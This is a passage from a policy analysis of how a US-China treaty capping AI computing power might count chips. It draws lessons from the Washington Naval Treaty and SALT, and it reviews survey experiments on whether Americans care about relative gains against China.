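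Each rule also has a weakness. Under the location rule, both countries could keep their new chips out of the count by putting them all abroad. The owner rule would let an American company do the same with its Gulf data centre by selling it to a local fund and renting it back. The user rule closes both loopholes, but customers can change by the hour, and inspectors would need to see who was really behind each account.

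Even a company's nationality can be unclear. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a California server maker whose parent is the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years, and ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using its servers.

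The best rule depends on the danger a government wants to guard against. Rented chips can run experiments just as well as owned ones, so the user rule suits a government worried about a rival's research. In a crisis, though, the American owner could cut the Chinese firm off, and the Gulf state could seize the building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that countries relying on foreign providers could lose access when they most need it. If Beijing therefore valued a rented chip half as much as an owned one, the ratio in the example would be 6.7:1.

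The choice of rule also greatly changes the real ratio. The ratio of about 6:1 derived earlier from ChinaTalk's figures counts the chips that Chinese firms use abroad as Chinese. Without those chips, the ratio is about 10:1.

### How Washington has counted

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework relied mainly on location and the owner's nationality, and put countries into three tiers. The 18 close allies and chipmaking partners in the first tier could buy unlimited chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could buy none. Each country in the second tier could import 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, about 0.25% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the world stock. Companies from second-tier countries could apply for much larger allowances if they met security conditions.

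American companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad had to keep at least half their compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. If the American chips in the Gulf example belonged to one company, it could have put at most 770,000 of its 11 million chips there.

CSIS expected resentment over the middle tier, which included Poland and the Baltic states despite their support for American security policy. It also thought that some middle-tier countries might work together to build AI systems good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. If that happened, AI competition would have become slightly more like the many-state world Snidal described.

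The United States never enforced the framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, and formally rescinded it in the rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The new rule counts computing power mainly by who uses it. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by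 spreading a customer's work across them. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Whether a chip needs a licence still depends partly on location and ownership. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need one because of the risk of smuggling, unless they are for a company whose ultimate parent is American. A chip in Malaysia may therefore need no licence while Microsoft uses it, but need one once ByteDance rents it. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

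If Washington used this method in treaty talks, it would be asking Beijing to count rented chips as Chinese. Washington might then find it awkward to argue that chips American companies rent from foreign owners aren't American.

### British and French missiles in the SALT talks

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Britain and France had their own nuclear missile submarines, and the Soviet Union wanted those missiles to count because it saw them as a threat in addition to the American ones. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the superpowers' different alliances made it hard to define an overall balance. The United States had to defend allies across oceans, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours.

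The two governments avoided the problem without settling it. Their 1972 agreement limited only their own submarine missiles, with a higher ceiling for the Soviet Union. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) records that Moscow added a statement claiming the right to add submarines if America's NATO allies increased their number of modern submarines. Washington did not accept this claim. The outline for the next treaty, which the two sides agreed at Vladivostok in 1974, again left out other countries' nuclear forces, along with American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe.

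Britain and France had good reasons to stay out of the limits. According to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, their arsenals were so far behind that limits would have kept them from building forces that could reliably retaliate. They feared that joint ceilings with the United States would make them depend more on American war plans. Moscow also wanted them to end their nuclear cooperation with the United States, which Britain especially needed. The PIR Center thinks Moscow probably used the issue partly as leverage.

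European governments could object to a compute cap for much the same reason, since a freeze would hold them at less than 5% of the world total. But Beijing would have a stronger case for counting an American company's data centre in Britain. Washington has authority over the company, so the data centre is more like an American weapon based in Europe than a British missile.

Leaving allies out of the count was tolerable in the 1970s partly because their forces were small compared with the superpowers'. Allied compute is small now, but it could grow much faster than a submarine fleet. Suppose a treaty holds the United States at 10 million chips and China at 1 million, while America's allies have another million. If the allies' stock grows to 10 million, the bilateral ratio is still 10:1, but the ratio between the American bloc and China rises from 11:1 to 20:1.

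### When counting blocs helps

Counting the allies from the start would prevent this, but it would make the treaty much harder to negotiate. Washington would have to be responsible for chips it doesn't control, and each ally would want a share of the bloc's allowance. The two sides would also have to agree which bloc the Emirates belong to. And if Snidal is right, sorting many countries into two camps recreates the situation in which relative gains do the most harm.

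A looser arrangement could borrow from the Soviet statement of 1972, but this time with both sides agreeing to it. The treaty could cap only American and Chinese chips, but let China add one chip for every ten that America's allies add beyond an agreed level. China would have less to fear from allied growth, and no ally would need to sign anything. Someone would still have to count the allies' chips.

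Third states can also help the two sides divide the gains. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi study Austria and Prussia, bitter rivals in the eighteenth century that managed to divide Poland but not several German territories they wanted. Poland lost territory in that compromise, whereas a Gulf state that rented out chips would earn money from a compromise on compute caps.

Suppose Washington insists on 10:1 because it fears a Chinese breakout, while Beijing wants 5:1 for its companies and researchers. The million rented chips in the Gulf would satisfy both, because the ratio would be 10:1 if chips are counted by location and 5:1 if they are counted by user. Washington could still cut off the rented chips, which makes the offer easier for Washington to make but less attractive to Beijing, which wants to stop depending on American technology. The November rule doesn't prevent such an offer, because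 American officials review licence applications case by case.

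## What past arms limits with unequal ceilings show

Great powers have signed unequal limits before, on battleships in 1922 and on nuclear missiles in 1972. In both cases, people on the side with the lower limit soon demanded equality. Japan left the naval agreement when it didn't get parity, while the United States stayed in the missile agreement and negotiated equal ceilings for its successor.

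### Battleships and the width of the Pacific

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited them to Washington, along with France and Italy, and proposed that they stop building and scrap many ships. The treaty they signed in February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

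| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, which gave Japan 60% of American strength. The Japanese navy had wanted 70% since 1907. Asada, in *From Washington to London*, traces that figure to the belief that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, which is below that threshold. At 60%, it would be 67% stronger, which is above it.

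Ten points mattered so much because naval planners thought fighting strength rose with the square of numbers, as in the drone example. A larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In a worked example on NavWeaps, a naval history website, the weaker fleet falls further behind as the battle goes on. Planners also thought a fleet lost strength the farther it sailed, as ships wore out and used up fuel far from a dockyard. A common rule of thumb put the loss from crossing the Pacific at about 30%.

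Suppose ten American battleships cross the ocean and arrive with the fighting power of seven. Seven Japanese battleships would match them, at 49 to 49. Six would have a strength of only 36, and after sinking all of them the Americans would still have the equivalent of

√(49 − 36) ≈ 3.6 ships

If an attacker loses a share L of its effective ships in crossing the Pacific, Japan needs a ratio of at least 1 − L to be safe. The two navies disagreed about L. In 1927 an American admiral told the Japanese that even a 50% ratio would practically give them parity in their home waters, which implies that a fleet would lose half its strength in the crossing.

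### Why Japan took 60%

Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led its delegation and overruled his own naval experts. He believed that Japan couldn't win a building race against the United States and would ruin itself trying. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record, quotes the minutes of Kato's talks with Hughes. Kato asked how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public, who he said were always alarmed by news of American fortifications in the Pacific. In return for accepting this limit, he suggested that both countries stop building such fortifications.

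The treaty froze naval bases and fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and on several Japanese islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan), but exempted Hawaii. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have nowhere nearby to repair and refuel. If that raised the share of its strength that the fleet lost crossing the ocean from 30% to 40%, a Japanese fleet 60% the size of the American one would be as safe as one at 70% had been before.

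The United States gave up little that it would have used. An American admiral remarked in 1936 that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. John Maurer, writing in the same book as Asada, concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller battle fleet. Similarly, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the ratio made Japan practically immune from naval attack in East Asian waters.

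### Cruisers, the London treaty and Japan's withdrawal

The Washington treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies soon built cruisers up to those limits. Maurer thinks this competition was far cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been, so the shift to cruisers undid only part of what the signatories had gained.

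The new cruisers also weakened the protection that distance gave Japan. The Japanese naval staff wrote in 1929 that the cruisers' long range let the United States link its scattered Pacific outposts, so that the ocean was "seemingly reduced to an American lake". Japan now insisted on 70% of American strength in cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 had already failed, mainly because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruisers.

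The 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed Japan just under 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall. Japan's limit for heavy cruisers was 60%, but the Americans promised to delay building three of theirs, which would keep the actual ratio slightly above 70% until 1936. Japan also got parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. The naval staff hated this term, though it was the most generous on paper. Japan planned to use submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, not to fight other submarines, so it cared about its own total and wanted 78,000 tons.

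Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the naval staff's objections, and an assassin fatally wounded him that November. Opponents of the treaties then forced many supporters out of the navy. Japan renounced the Washington treaty in the mid-1930s and walked out of the next naval conference, still demanding parity. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

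### How the three positions fare on the naval treaties

A neorealist would predict a treaty that left the balance roughly as it was, and the Washington treaty did so, at least for ships afloat. Japan at first kept 301,320 tons of capital ships and the United States 500,650, also a ratio of 60%. Hughes said it was essential to maintain "the relative naval strength of the United States", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *London Treaty and American Naval Policy*. Japan's acceptance is also easy to explain if Kato expected a worse ratio without a treaty. Grieco predicted that states leave agreements whose terms favour their rivals, and Japan did, but only after more than a decade.

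As institutionalists would expect, the treaty brought large shared savings, a side payment to Japan, and further talks to adjust the terms. They would also expect regular dealings to build confidence, but the Japanese navy became more hostile. In 1923 Japan's official defence policy named the United States as the country's main potential enemy and called a clash inevitable. Any member could also end the treaty from the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice, which gave its opponents a date to aim for.

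Powell's view best explains the exchange of ships for bases. The freeze on fortifications didn't change the ratio, but it made an American attack harder, and Japan then accepted a ratio it had resisted. His view also explains why Japan worried more when cruisers made distance less of an obstacle. It explains the demand for parity less well. The American admiral William Pratt argued in 1934 that Japan didn't need a higher ratio for its security, according to a newspaper report, *Not Justified*. The Japanese navy itself had calculated that 70% was enough for defence. Powell might answer that Japan, which had invaded Manchuria in 1931, now wanted a fleet for more than defence. But Kato Kanji, the navy's leading opponent of the treaties, had argued since 1921 that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity as a matter of honour. His argument is closer to Keohane's positional goods than to a calculation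 about war.

All three theories treat Japan as a single decision maker, but the two Katos drew opposite conclusions from the same ratio. In 1928 a navy committee still called the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it held down two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. Japan's relative position hadn't changed enough by 1934 to explain its change of policy by itself, so the explanation has to include the change in the navy's leadership.

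### Fewer missiles but more warheads

In 1972 the United States was the side that accepted the smaller number. The interim agreement from SALT I, the first round of the arms talks, froze missile launchers for five years. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
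| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Highest number permitted on submarines | 710 | 950 |

Either country could add submarine launchers up to the figures in the last row, but only by retiring the same number of old launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept about 38% more launchers than the United States.

The agreement didn't limit bombers, American aircraft based near Soviet territory, or the number of warheads on each missile. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States led in all of these. It was already fitting submarine missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. If every Soviet missile had carried one warhead, the United States would have needed an average of only 1.38 warheads per missile to match the Soviet total.

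The unequal freeze gave the United States a lower ceiling, but it also left the country in a better position relative to the Soviet Union than no agreement would have. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, says that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The freeze held it to 62. A new American submarine couldn't enter service before 1978.

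Besides complaining about British and French missiles, Moscow argued that American submarine bases abroad put it at a disadvantage, because its own submarines had no such bases near their targets. According to FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), Moscow said its higher ceiling only partly made up for this. Washington rejected the argument but still agreed to the higher Soviet ceiling.

### The demand for equal numbers

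Many in Congress disliked the lower American figures. Senator Henry Jackson added an amendment to the agreement's approval that asked the president to ensure that no future treaty would hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. One reason for worry, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*, an article on the debate, was that the Soviet Union could replace its 313 heaviest missiles with a new type that carried nearly twice the payload. Bigger missiles can carry more warheads, so the American advantage that made the unequal freeze tolerable might not last.

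In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings for the next treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* records a combined limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which up to 1,320 could be for missiles with multiple warheads. Ford called these "firm and equal limits" in remarks kept by the Ford Library.

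The limits were less equal in effect. On the 1972 figures, Soviet missile launchers would leave room under the ceiling for only 42 bombers, while the United States would have room for 690. But the text kept the earlier ban on converting silos for heavy missiles, which let the Soviet Union keep a type of weapon that the United States couldn't match, so each side could claim equality while keeping some of what it valued most.

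Neorealists can explain most of this. Washington accepted fewer missiles while its other advantages compensated, and sought better terms once those advantages seemed likely to fade. Institutionalists can point to the five-year limit, the commission that handled disputes, and the promise of further talks. These provisions let Washington accept an unequal deal in 1972 and seek more equal terms two years later.

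Powell's view correctly predicts that both countries would sign, since neither could use a 38% lead in launchers to escape retaliation. It would also predict little concern about the gap, yet Jackson's amendment became law. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, supporters of that later treaty thought small differences in forces didn't matter, while opponents thought even small Soviet advantages did, because they believed the United States was becoming inferior. Americans may have disagreed about whether a nuclear lead was usable, which would fit Powell's model, but they may also have simply disliked having the lower number. We can't tell from the treaty record which motive was at work.

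### Whether compute has anything like an ocean

Two cases can't settle which theory is right, especially since governments signed in both, which tells us little about when they refuse. The inequalities were also mild compared with the present compute ratio of about 9:1. France did accept a cap of only a third of American battleship tonnage after demanding as much as Japan, but Maurer explains that it couldn't afford the larger fleet anyway. This suggests that a follower may accept a very unequal cap if it has no hope of catching up, and Beijing doesn't seem to think it is in that position.

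Distance does little to protect a country from AI itself, whereas the Pacific weakened fleets that had to cross it. A hacking system can attack from the other side of the world at full strength. Distance still protects a country from drones and ships designed with AI.

A 10:1 lead in chips might put the follower at only a slightly greater disadvantage than a 5:3 lead in battleships did. Under the square rule, the battleship lead gave a strength advantage of about 2.8:1 before any loss from distance. If the speed of AI research rises with the square root of compute, the chip lead makes research about 3.2 times as fast. But the research advantage can compound because faster research can speed up later research, while one year's lead in battleships didn't make the next year's ships faster to build.

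A treaty could still limit what makes a compute lead dangerous, as the freeze on fortifications did for the American fleet. For example, it could keep chips in small, poorly connected groups, as Scher and Thiergart propose. In 1921, before he accepted the freeze, Hughes suggested letting either country fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then end the naval limits. A compute treaty could similarly let a country leave at once if its rival linked its chips into larger clusters. However, engineers could reconnect chips much faster than a country could build a naval base, which takes years and is easy to see.

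The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed alongside the 1972 freeze, may be a better model. It allowed each side only two missile-defence sites with 100 launchers each, and so protected both sides' ability to retaliate. Limits on interceptors in orbit and on systems for tracking submarines could do the same for China. They would make it harder for Washington to turn extra compute into a disarming strike, without changing the number of chips on either side. Washington, which withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002, might find these limits a much larger concession than leaving Guam unfortified.

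China's strengths in electricity, robots and manufacturing are weaker offsets than American warheads were under SALT. Extra warheads made up for fewer missiles because they did the same job, while a robot factory can't stop an attack on a computer network. Chinese drones and missiles could deter a war near Taiwan, but they wouldn't prevent the United States from pulling further ahead in AI research. The SALT offsets were also temporary. If a treaty relied on Chinese factories to balance American chips, the two countries would have to revise it as either advantage changed.

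Beijing might also borrow an argument from Kato Kanji. He thought the United States needed a smaller navy in peacetime because its industry could quickly build more ships in a war, while Japan would have to fight with the ships it had. On this view, even equal fleets would have favoured the United States. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, even in McGuire's high forecast. If a treaty capped chip stocks but not production, the United States could rebuild its lead after the treaty ended much faster than China could respond. Beijing could therefore ask for a higher ratio than it would need while the treaty lasted, or for limits on chip factories as well.

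## Whether Americans prefer relative to absolute gains against China

Survey experiments suggest that Americans become less willing to support a deal that benefits both countries when they learn that it benefits China more. There is much less evidence that they would give anything up to widen a US lead. Nearly all of this research concerns trade, and it surveys ordinary citizens rather than the people who negotiate treaties.

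A normal poll can't show whether Americans prefer relative to absolute gains. Someone who opposes an AI treaty with China may think it would hurt the United States, or may accept that it would help but object that it would help China more. Researchers therefore show each person a version of a deal with randomly varied terms. The groups who see different versions are alike on average, so a difference in their support comes from the terms.

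### Deals with different partners and different gains

Rousseau's *Motivations for choice* (2002) is an early example. Students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia read about a trade agreement that would bring small economic gains to the United States and large ones to another country, which varied between respondents. They were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of attack is unlikely to explain this, since Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. But the other country gained more in every version, so the study could not measure how much the gap itself reduced support.

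In December 2013, Mutz and Kim (2017, *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*) described a trade policy with an unnamed partner country to 2,350 Americans. One group read that the policy would create American jobs and cost jobs in the partner country, another read the reverse, and a third read that both countries would gain jobs. Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Only 22% favoured the policy when one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain one. As long as Americans gained, it made no difference on average whether the partner gained or lost. Mean support in those two groups was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale.

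The average combines groups with different preferences. Mutz and Kim had earlier measured participants' social dominance orientation, which is how much a person prefers hierarchy to equality. People above the median liked the policy better when the partner lost jobs, while people below it preferred both countries to gain. The half of the sample who already believed that trade helps employment in either America or other countries at the other's expense also preferred the partner to lose. In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee (2020) develop the same idea, expecting people to give less weight to foreigners' livelihoods when they see trade as a competition. If they are right, calling AI development a race could make an unequal cap less popular.

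Two features of Mutz and Kim's design make their result hard to interpret. Respondents thought the United States gained more when the partner lost, although the text described the same American gain either way, so some may have favored the partner's loss because they thought it brought a larger absolute gain. Also, a policy that eliminates foreign jobs both widens the American lead and does harm, so opposition to the harm could have offset support for the lead.

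### When the partner is China

An experiment on 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war, avoids the second problem. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) describe it in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* as the closest to their own work. Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and the trading partner's citizens, and a random half of them also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more. Others read that imposing limits would help Americans and hurt the partner, and some of them also read that the partner's losses would be significantly larger than the American gains. The table shows how the extra sentence changed support on a scale from 0 to 6.

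| Extra information | Partner is China | Partner is "Country X" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both gain, but the partner gains much more | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Americans gain, and the partner loses much more than they gain | −0.57 | −0.80 |

The first row is the best evidence that Americans care about China's relative gains. It is less certain that they mind China's gains more than other countries'. A calculation from the published significance levels suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between −0.71 and −0.29 about one time in ten.

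The second row is evidence against a simple wish to beat China, because the extra sentence made the American relative gain bigger and support fell. Many respondents wrote that they didn't want to hurt people abroad. No group read that both countries would gain and the United States would gain more, so the experiment didn't test whether Americans value a lead that harms nobody. The sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but reweighting it to match the population didn't change the main results.

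Nguyen and colleagues studied how the prospect of national decline affects support for trade. Between November 2020 and February 2021, they asked 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese about a possible trade agreement. Most respondents first saw a graph projecting their country's economy and the partner's to 2030. On a scale from −2 to 2, average American support was 0.7 with no graph, 0.4 if the graph showed an unnamed partner overtaking the United States, and 0.1 if that partner was China. The draft reports these drops as 43% and 86%, which makes them sound larger than 0.3 and 0.6 points on a scale that spans four points. Americans who read that their country was pulling further ahead were no more supportive of the agreement than those who saw no graph.

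About half of the fall with China therefore comes from decline and the rest from naming China. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect of decline to worry about unequal gains, but they didn't tell respondents how the agreement would divide its benefits. People who see their country declining may simply become more cautious about trade. The analysis also excluded the 27% of Americans who answered "don't know".

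The finding is still awkward for a compute cap. Opponents of a treaty with a common ceiling would publicize the same kind of graph, showing the American lead shrinking from 10:1 to parity.

### Fear, winning and fairness

Respondents who reject a deal because China gains more may fear a stronger China, want their own country to win as sports fans do, or think the terms are unfair. Researchers can tell these motives apart by changing the deal in ways that should affect each one differently.

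| Change to a deal in which the partner gains more | Fear of a stronger rival | Wish to win | Sense of fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The partner becomes a close ally | objection mostly goes away | objection stays if the ally is a competitor | objection stays |
| The gains can't serve military ends | objection shrinks | no change | no change |
| The partner contributed more | no change | no change | objection shrinks |
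| The gains become equal, and then tilt towards the United States | support keeps rising | support keeps rising | support peaks at equality |

Experiments have covered some of these rows. Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, varied whether the partner was an ally or an enemy and whether it was rich or poor. Americans most wanted to restrict trade when a rich enemy gained more than they did. This result fits an explanation based on fear better than Rousseau's result for Japan does, although people may also begrudge an enemy its gains without fearing it.

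The best work on the last two rows is *Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2020), which reports two experiments on several thousand Americans. The first varied how much each country conceded in a trade deal. Respondents supported equal concessions as strongly as a deal in which the United States conceded less, and they judged the equal deal fairer. They disliked deals in which the United States conceded more than its partner. The second experiment varied the trade balance and how productive each country's workers were. Respondents most favoured balanced trade between equally productive workers, but they thought a US deficit was no fairer when American workers were the less productive ones.

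Brutger and Rathbun call this myopic fairness. People want equal gains, but they apply that standard much more strictly when their own country gets less. In terms of Grieco's k, Americans put weight on gaps that favour the partner and little or none on gaps that favour the United States. This fits the repaired version of the formula, in which a state gets nothing extra from being ahead, and that version leaves more room for a cap than the original does.

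Fairness seems to matter in security disputes too. In *A Preference for War* (2016), Gottfried and Trager asked Americans about a hypothetical territorial dispute with Russia. Brutger and Rathbun report that an even split got slightly more support than a settlement that favoured the United States. People motivated by fear or a wish to win would be expected to prefer the settlement that favoured their own side.

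People who care about fairness may still oppose a cap that is the same for both countries. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes equality, meaning equal shares, from equity, meaning shares in proportion to what each side put in. Americans who care about equality tend to favour policies that raise joint gains, while those who care about equity favour policies that maximize relative gains. Someone who cares about equity could argue that American companies paid for ten times as many chips and should keep ten times as many. That person would oppose an equal cap as firmly as a neorealist would, even without considering the risk of war.

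None of these studies tested the second row, which matters most for Powell's argument that gaps are dangerous only when force is usable. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a version about military spending for their pilot studies but cut it to keep the remaining groups large enough.

### What Chinese respondents say

In the same survey, Chinese support for the trade agreement averaged 0.8 without a graph and about 0.7 when an unnamed partner was overtaking China, a smaller fall than in the United States. Support was lowest, 28% below the group without a graph, among Chinese respondents who read that China was overtaking the United States. Someone who cared mainly about relative position should have welcomed that news. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the low support reflects reluctance to trade with the United States at a tense time.

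Chinese respondents might reject a compute cap partly to retaliate for years of American chip controls, and a pollster could easily mistake this for worry about the ratio of American to Chinese compute. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), which reports three experiments in China, found that American protectionism made Chinese citizens less willing to trade, partly because they wanted to retaliate against the United States. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result.

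Distrust is another possibility. Schweinberger (2022) studied how accusations of broken promises affect support for trade in both countries, with 4,181 respondents. Distrust of this kind is closer to the liberal institutionalists' worry about cheating than to Grieco's worry about gaps in gains. None of these studies presents Chinese citizens with a deal and varies how much each side gains from it, so there is no Chinese figure comparable to the −0.71.

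### From trade to chips, and from voters to governments

Americans could worry more about relative gains in chips than in trade, because they can more easily imagine an army using chips. But they could worry less if a cap is presented as a way to avoid a catastrophe. Rousseau found that people often pursue relative gains when they have something to gain and absolute gains when they have something to lose. If that pattern holds for AI, the same treaty would be more popular as protection from disaster than as a plan for sharing the benefits of AI, though only among people who believe the disaster could happen.

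Americans' preferences may also depend on whether gains are compared as ratios or as absolute differences. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratio between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute difference did. A treaty that halved both countries' chip stocks would keep the ratio between them the same but shrink the American lead, so its American supporters would cite the ratio and its opponents the smaller lead.

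Public opinion limits which agreements a government can sign but doesn't determine the government's own goals. Leaders do talk as if voters cared about fairness. Brutger and Rathbun counted 584 uses of "fair trade" by American presidents since 1948. Of the 96 specific enough to classify, 88 were about equal treatment of American goods. When the Senate considered SALT, Jackson's amendment called for equal numbers, which suggests that a lower American figure is hard to defend even when other advantages make up for it. China has no national elections, but its government held a public consultation in 2018 on how to respond to American tariffs.

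The officials who would negotiate a cap know things that survey respondents don't, including how good their own side's models are and what the military could do with them, so direct comparisons of experts and the public are valuable. Powers and Strange gave the same scenarios to ordinary Americans and to staff of foreign-policy think tanks and non-governmental organisations. They asked how threatening a rising power seemed, given its foreign aid, investments and rhetoric, but didn't ask whether a deal that favoured it was acceptable. Even if both groups had answered identically, the study wouldn't show how officials judge unequal gains. Trade experiments on the public are better evidence about whether Congress would accept a cap than about whether a president would propose one.

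### An experiment on compute caps

A direct test would describe a treaty and vary the things that the theories disagree about. Every respondent would first read that without a treaty the United States would keep ten times as much AI computing power as the other country. The treaty would then differ at random:

| Feature | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| American lead under the treaty | 20:1, 10:1 or 5:1 |
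| Chance of an AI catastrophe without the treaty | 1%, 10% or 30% |
| Military use of the permitted chips | allowed, or banned and inspected |
| Other country | China, or an unnamed ally |

This makes 36 treaties. People who want to win should prefer 20:1 to 10:1, while people who only dislike falling behind should rate those two the same and 5:1 lower. If Powell is right, the penalty for 5:1 should shrink when inspectors keep the military from using the chips. If it doesn't, either respondents don't trust the inspectors or their objection was never about war. A follow-up question could show which. The researchers should also ask respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is, because many won't believe the figure they were given.

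Testing whether fairness affects support requires a separate comparison in which the treaty stays the same and only its description changes. Half the respondents could read that each country will scrap 50% of its chips, and the rest that the United States will scrap 5 million chips and China 500,000. The military balance is the same under both descriptions, so any difference in support would have to come from how people judge the sacrifice.

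To estimate k, the researchers would also have to state how much each country gains economically and vary the two amounts independently. If an extra unit of American gain changes support by a, and an extra unit of Chinese gain changes it by b, Grieco's formula gives

k = −b / (a + b)

If support rises by 0.3 for each unit the United States gains and falls by 0.1 for each unit China gains, k is 0.1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 0.5. The estimate should use only treaties in which China gains more, since k may not apply to the others.

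The main obstacle is the sample size required. Suppose the move from 10:1 to 5:1 lowers support by 0.71 points when military use is allowed, as China's larger gain did in 2018, and by half as much when it is banned. If answers vary as widely as they did then, the researchers would need about 4,300 people, each reading about China at one of those two ratios, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two drops. The other versions would require additional people, unless each person judged several treaties.

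The Chinese version of the survey should ask about the same caps from the perspective of the country with less compute, which would welcome a 5:1 ratio but not a freeze at 10:1. A smaller sample of former officials and legislative staff in each country could show whether the people closest to the decision react to the ratio as the public does.
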